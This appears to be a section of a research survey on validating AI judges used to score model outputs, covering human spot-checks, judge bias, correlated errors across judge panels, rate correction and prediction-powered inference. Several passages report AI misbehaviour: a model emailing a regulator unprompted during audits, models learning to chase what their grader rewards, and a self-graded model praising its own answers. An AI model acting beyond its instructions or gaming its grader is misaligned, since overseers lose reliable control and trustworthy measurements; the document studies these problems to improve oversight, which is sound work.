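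A person checked the judges on 30 of the 900 audits, ten for each judge, and one judge was right on seven of its ten. The 95% interval for that judge's accuracy runs from 35% to 93%. A check of this size can reveal a judge that is badly wrong, but it can't support fine comparisons between models, such as those between the three models Lim and Neo tested, which averaged 1.38, 1.50 and 1.53 on their broad scale from 1 to 10.

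HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, validates a judge more directly by comparing its verdicts with physicians' on individual criteria. For the user with the blood pressure tablets, a criterion might be that the answer advises speaking to a doctor before stopping them, which physicians can check by reading the answer. Deciding whether the whole answer is harmful requires many such decisions and a choice of how much each one counts. Developers could likewise divide sycophancy into observable parts, such as whether the answer corrects the user's false claim, and have people label those.

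### How the judge's own values enter the score

Asking a judge to rate how concerning a transcript is, from 1 to 10, leaves most of the standard to the judge. In some audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found evidence of wrongdoing and emailed a regulator without being asked. A judge would score this as very concerning if it gave most weight to staying within instructions, but might not if it gave more weight to preventing harm. Reasonable people could disagree in the same way, so a developer has to decide which standard the audit should apply.

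In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The scores changed with the judge's character.

The judges only slightly favoured stories from models with their own character or from their own model family. Character therefore seems to affect a judge's overall standard more than it causes favouritism. A uniformly harsher standard would raise every reported rate of misconduct but preserve the ranking of the tested models. A judge that penalises one kind of fault more heavily could also change the ranking. The experiment used stories, so the effect on safety transcripts could be larger or smaller.

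Judges from different companies apply different standards. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models use written scoring guides to rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher scores, while Claude Sonnet and Opus models were more conservative. A developer who switches judges but keeps the same alert threshold may therefore see the number of alerts change even though the agents behave as before.

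Two judges can also interpret the same instructions differently. To measure political bias, Anthropic compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts that ask for opposing political viewpoints. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude as a grader seemed to give more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers matched in substance and quality of presentation. Neither grader is obviously wrong, because "even-handed" can reasonably cover both content and presentation.

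*EigenBench* (2025) has models judge one another against a constitution, a written set of principles, and gives more weight to the judgments of models rated as following it better. The method assumes that a model that follows the principles well is also better at recognising when others do. That is plausible, but a model could behave well and still miss subtle faults. A large group of models that miss the same faults could also raise one another's influence, because the weights come from the models' own judgments.

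### Why a validated judge can fail after training

A judge that was accurate in testing can become inaccurate once developers use its scores to train a model. Training removes the faults the judge detects, while the faults it misses remain or become more common.

Suppose a judge detects 90% of blatant sycophancy and 20% of subtle sycophancy. Before training, a sample of 1,000 answers from a model includes 200 sycophantic ones, 180 blatant and 20 subtle. The judge flags 162 + 4 = 166 of these 200, a sensitivity of 83%. After training, the model writes 5 blatant and 45 subtle ones. The judge flags 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 of these 50 on average, a sensitivity of 27%.

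The same judge is now scoring different answers. Ignoring false alarms, the number of answers it flags falls by 92%, while the number of sycophantic answers falls by only 75%. Correcting for the judge's old sensitivity of 83% would give an estimate of about 16 sycophantic answers instead of 50. A developer has to measure the judge's errors again on the trained model's answers, including those the judge did not flag.

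A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues tested for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with code that can be written using either list comprehensions or for-loops. If a model learns that its grader scores list comprehensions higher and starts writing them, it may be seeking a higher score, or it may assume that the user prefers them too.

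To separate these explanations, researchers teach the model that the grader and the user have different preferences by training it further on invented documents that describe them. They then test which preference the model follows. Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and found that later versions followed the grader's preference more.

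This gives a reason to distrust tests of a judge that were done before training. A model that tailors its answers to the judge will write more of whatever the judge overrates, including errors that were rare in those tests. The run left out the safety training that developers normally add, so it does not show that every model trained against a judge will behave this way.

In the most extreme arrangement, a model grades itself. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers without any criteria. Zhong repeated the training 60 times, and the resulting models differed widely. Some claimed to have feelings, some produced nonsense, and some included praise for their own answers in the text, such as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong describes it as a toy project, and developers who train on judge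 scores normally specify what the judge should reward.

Training against automatic scores can also produce real improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods that improved a model's results on public safety benchmarks. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark the agents had not used and in Petri audits, so the gains did not come only from exploiting the original benchmarks' scoring. But Petri's judge is itself a language model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as judges used in training. Human labels on a sample of the trained model's answers would be a more independent check.

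The table gives the best evidence for each property. Its agreement figures apply only to the judges and kinds of text that the researchers tested.

| Property | Best evidence | Agreement found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, standard examples | Eiras and colleagues, 100 replies | 70% to 93% accuracy against people | Some judges missed far more harm when the style changed |
| Harmfulness, replies to attacks | *A Coin Flip for Safety*, 6,642 labels | Slightly above 50% accuracy on a balanced subset | People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged |
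| Honesty | Ren and colleagues, comparison of stated beliefs with later statements | People can check the comparison but not the belief | The model's answer to a neutral question may not show its belief |
| Whether an agent verified its work | *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, 81 comparable records | Kappa of 0.29 against people | Human annotators agreed with one another no better |
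| Sycophancy | *Audit tools of the trade*, 240 transcripts | Alpha of 0.75 among three models | Agreement between models does not test accuracy |
| Mixed behaviours in audits | Gupta and colleagues, 40 transcripts | Rank correlation of 0.86 with people for the best judge | About three transcripts for each behaviour |

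## What can be established with few human labels or none

Gupta and colleagues had 40 human-labelled transcripts to check their judge, but many developers have no labels for the answers they want to grade. These developers can still test whether a judge's verdicts are consistent and whether they match those of other judges. Such tests can show that a judge is unreliable, but not that it is accurate.

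### What a judge's own consistency shows

Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders, as in the tests for order bias, also gives an upper limit on its accuracy. If one answer in each pair is better and the judge changes its choice on a share *c* of pairs when the order is swapped, at most 1 − *c*/2 of its verdicts can be right. On the creative writing in LongJudgeBench, this limit was 69% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 95% for Kimi-K2.6, but Kimi-K2.6's actual accuracy was only about 56%.

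Choi and colleagues built a more detailed test from item response theory, the statistics that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They gave seven models four versions of each judging prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They then fitted the equation

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*))).

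Here θ is the text's quality, which is the same for all four prompts. Each prompt has its own α, which measures how sharply the scores change with quality, and its own β*ₖ*, the quality above which a score of at least *k* is more likely than not. With α = 2, θ = 1 and β₄ = 0.5, the chance of a score of 4 or more is 73%.

Two measures can be computed without human labels. Prompt consistency measures how much quality varies among texts with the same score, and whether that spread changes from one prompt to another. Choi and colleagues accept a variation of up to 10%. Marginal reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and they require at least 0.70. No judge met both standards on every criterion.

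The measures can help identify ways to improve a judge. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue was, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning cut the variation between prompts from 28% to 1%. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised reliability from 0.57 to 0.95, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. A judge may also distinguish fewer levels of quality than its scale has. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but comparison with human scores showed that it separated only three levels of quality.

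Judges of generated and edited images were very sensitive to the prompt's wording, but their marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than on most of the text tasks. Yet their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. These measures can't detect that mismatch, because θ comes entirely from the judge's own scores. For example, a judge that rewarded bright colours under all four prompts would have high reliability, because θ would measure brightness instead of quality.

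### Why agreement between judges can mislead

Adding more judges can help if they make different mistakes, but judges that share mistakes can agree often and still be inaccurate. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 answers. All three are wrong about the same 40, and each is also wrong about two more that the other judges get right. Any two of them agree on 96 answers, but each is right on only 58, and their majority vote is right on 60.

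Suppose three other judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Their majority vote is right 97% of the time, so this panel is far more accurate than the previous one even though its judges agree less often.

If mistakes really are independent, a developer can calculate accuracy from agreement. Let *a*₁₂ be the share of answers on which judges 1 and 2 agree, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their accuracies, the same for faulty and faultless answers. Then *a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), which rearranges to

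2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

Three judges give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, so

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1).

For the independent panel, every pair of judges has an agreement rate of 0.82, so the right-hand side is 0.64 and *p*₁ is 0.90, the correct value. This assumes that the judges do better than guessing, because 0.10 would fit equally well. For the panel with shared mistakes, every pair has an agreement rate of 0.96, and the formula gives an accuracy of 98% even though the judges are right 58% of the time.

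The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, applies the same idea to any number of judges and lets each judge have different error rates for different labels. It starts with the majority vote as provisional labels and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then recalculates the probability of every label, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. The method assumes independence when it combines the verdicts, because it multiplies their probabilities as if each verdict were separate evidence.

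### How often judges make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

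Some of this overlap would occur among people too, because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will also agree on answers that the key marks as wrong. Neither explanation helps a developer who wants independent judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the rest, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because every mistake they shared with it counted as correct.

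In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues used a measure of similarity that corrects for chance and accounts for the probabilities models give each option as well as the options they choose. Across more than 100 open models, more capable models made mistakes more like those of other developers' models of the same class. If the trend continues, stronger judges will each be more accurate, but combining them will help less.

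Kohli measured the effect on a panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common verdict served as the reference label. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

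The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation with independent mistakes, the same judges reached about 94%. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the majority vote. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason first made their mistakes more alike.

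Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "shared mistakes" may be reasonable minority readings. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were also equivalent to only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where the labels are less open to interpretation.

Disagreement between judges still helps show which answers people should check. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and when they didn't, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. A developer can send the disputed answers to people first, but people also need to check a sample of the undisputed ones, because the judges can all make the same mistake.

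### Correcting a rate with labelled answers

A developer who has measured a judge's error rates on labelled answers can correct its totals by solving the pass-rate formula given earlier. If *r* is the share of answers the judge flags and *p* the true share that are faulty, the solution is

*p* = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Among 10,000 answers, it flags 160 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, for a total of 650. The raw flag rate of 6.5% is more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of the flags are right, even though the judge's accuracy is about 95%. Correcting the flag rate for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

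That result is exact only if the specificity is known exactly. If the labelled sample gave an estimate of 0.97, the corrected rate would be 4.5%. An estimate of 0.93 would give −0.7%, which is impossible. With 200 labelled answers, the estimated specificity is often off by two or three points. When faults are rare, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so most of the labels should go to faultless answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a procedure for dividing the labels between faulty and faultless answers, starting with a small pilot sample.

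With so few labels, it can be better to ignore the judge and count the faults that people find. The same paper shows that, for a judge with the same accuracy *q* on faulty and faultless answers, the correction beats human labels alone only if the fault rate *p* lies within √(1/2 − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²)) of one half. This requires *q* to be at least 85%, and with *q* = 90% the fault rate has to be between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

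The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that flags at random, so errors are magnified when the judge is close to random. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores, and 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49) after a correction that used one set of error rates for both models.

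Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate and letting them differ between groups of outputs. This helps only if a developer can tell in advance which groups have different error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

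Another method, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates and measures how far the judge's average is off. People label a random sample of *n* answers, and the judge scores these and a much larger set of *N* others. Let *h* be the human verdict and *j* the judge's, with 1 for faulty and 0 for faultless. The estimate is

(average of *j* over the *N* answers) + (average of *h* − *j* over the *n* labelled answers).

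Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of the large set. On 400 labelled answers, it flags 26 and people flag 8, so the average difference (human minus judge) is −18/400, or −4.5 percentage points. Adding this to 6.5% gives an estimate of 2.0%. The estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is, because adding the difference cancels the judge's bias.

A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add up to

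Var(*j*)/*N* + Var(*h* − *j*)/*n*.

Judge verdicts are easy to collect in bulk, so *N* can be large enough to make the first term negligible, leaving Var(*h* − *j*)/*n*. Human labels alone would give Var(*h*)/*n*, so the method helps only if *h* − *j* varies less than *h*.

When faults are rare, adding a judge to the human labels may increase the variance. The difference *h* − *j* between the human label and the judge's label is zero when the two agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average difference. For the harmfulness judge, that is 0.053 − 0.045² = 0.051. The variance of the human labels alone is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, so adding the judge makes the variance 2.6 times as large.

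A weight λ on the judge's contribution solves this problem. The estimate becomes the human average on the labelled answers, plus λ times the gap between the judge's averages on the large and the labelled set. For large *N* its variance is

[Var(*h*) − 2λ Cov(*h*, *j*) + λ² Var(*j*)] / *n*.

The variance is lowest when λ = Cov(*h*, *j*)/Var(*j*), which leaves Var(*h*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. With this weight, the variance can't be higher than with human labels alone, since ρ² is never negative. The table gives each method's standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) in percentage points, for 200 randomly chosen labelled answers and a very large unlabelled set.

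| Method | 2% faulty, sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 | 50% faulty, both 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Rate correction | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| The same with the best weight | 0.9 | 2.1 |

With the judge, 200 labels are as useful as about 244 without it in the first case, and about 556 in the second. The figure of 244 is somewhat optimistic, because a random sample of 200 answers contains only about four harmful ones, too few to estimate the weight well.

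The order of the last three rows holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the rate correction in large samples, and that for yes-or-no verdicts the weighted version matches the most efficient estimator possible.

Their proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones under test. Developers often reuse an older labelled set, perhaps one whose answers have many more faults. Prediction-powered inference is then biased, but the rate correction still works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. A set filled with difficult cases probably fails that condition too.

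### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on every method of this kind. It assumes yes-or-no scores, a random sample of answers with both human and judge verdicts, and a further random set with judge verdicts only. Any unbiased estimate that uses only these verdicts has at least as much variance as the weighted method above. A judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

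They then showed that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model under test, ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, no matter how many unlabelled answers it scores.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge is right about 90 of those 100 answers. In the most helpful case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, and its ten mistakes are rejections of right ones. A rejected answer then has a 50% chance of being right, so people still have to check it. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, which makes each human label as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge's ten mistakes were instead to accept the ten wrong answers, it would accept every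 answer and save no human labels, even though its accuracy would still be 90%.

Dorner and colleagues were concerned with new models, which may be better than any available judge, but their condition also covers strong judges of rare faults. The "model's accuracy" in the theorem is the share of acceptable answers, which is 98% in the harmfulness example. Unless a judge's verdicts are right more than 98% of the time, it can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even if it is a much better model than the chatbot. The same limit applies to any judge that is no more accurate than a program that always gives the most common verdict.

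In practice, the savings were often smaller. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and on MT-Bench, the savings factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped somewhat, but a similar limit still applied to the weighted method.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges can multiply the value of human labels by up to 4. That accuracy is plausible when the judge has a reference answer, a program's output or a record of an agent's actions, but much less so when it has to find what is missing from a research report.

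Choosing which answers to label can also help, because the theorem assumes a random choice. In the harmfulness example, a developer could label 100 of the flagged answers and 100 of the unflagged ones, then weight the two results by the size of each group. The standard error would be about 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 for 200 random labels, so each label would be as useful as slightly more than two random ones. Labelling only the flagged answers would require fewer labels, but the developer would not find the 40 harmful answers that the judge missed. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with grouped samples, adding a judge rarely improved on grouped human labels alone by more than a factor of 2 when the models under test were strong.

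### How good are human labels for long answers?

All of these corrections move the judge's figures towards the labellers' figures. If the true rate of harmful answers is 2% and the labellers miss 30% of them but raise no false alarms, a perfect correction gives 1.4%. Human mistakes also distort the judge's measured error rates. When the judge catches a fault that a person overlooks, the catch is counted as a false alarm. A fault that both overlook isn't counted as a miss, which makes the judge look more sensitive than it is.

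In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice errors in answers of different lengths. Twenty-four professionals read 15 answers by GPT-5 to reasoning questions and decided whether each was correct. Seven of the answers contained a planted error, a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. The table shows the estimated chance of a correct verdict, with 95% intervals for the faulty answers.

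| Length of answer | Faulty answers recognised | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 71% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 79% |

For these people, sensitivity + specificity − 1 is about −0.04, 0.35 and 0.10. They did no better than guessing on short answers. A rate correction divides by this measure, so values this close to zero would make it useless, and one such reader per answer can't serve as a reference.

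The apparent advantage of medium length is doubtful. The intervals overlap, and there were only seven faulty answers, two or three for each length, so one unusually hard question could produce the pattern. The "long" answers were also at most 150 words, so the experiment doesn't directly test reports of 10,000 words. The more worrying result is that people missed so many errors in texts they could read in under a minute.

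Experts with more time should do better, but a long report gives them more to check. People can give more dependable labels by checking small pieces, such as whether a cited source supports a sentence, than by passing or failing a whole report. Planting known errors in some of the texts gives a rough estimate of how many errors the labellers catch.

### When experts disagree for good reasons

Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two experienced managers may prefer different plans for the same company because they accept different risks. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, relies on expert evaluators and acknowledges that another group would produce different numbers. Adding newer models is also difficult because the original experts may no longer be available.

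A majority vote hides such differences. Of the 1,000 sentence pairs in Kohli's main test, only 179 had a label that at least 80 of the 100 people chose. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, a developer learns little about the judge by scoring the second label as an error. It is more useful to ask the judge what share of people would choose each label and compare its answer with the actual split.

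Prediction-powered inference can work even when experts disagree about an answer. The human verdict *h* can be the share of experts who would accept the answer, such as 0.6, and the formulas stay the same because they use only averages and variances. The yes-or-no rate correction can't use such shares directly, because sensitivity and specificity are defined only when every answer is either faulty or not. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that experts agree or have settled their differences by a fixed procedure.

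The result then describes a particular group of experts, and its precision depends on both the number of experts and the number of answers they label. If the same three people label 5,000 answers instead of 500, the error bars shrink, but the estimate still reflects those three people's priorities.
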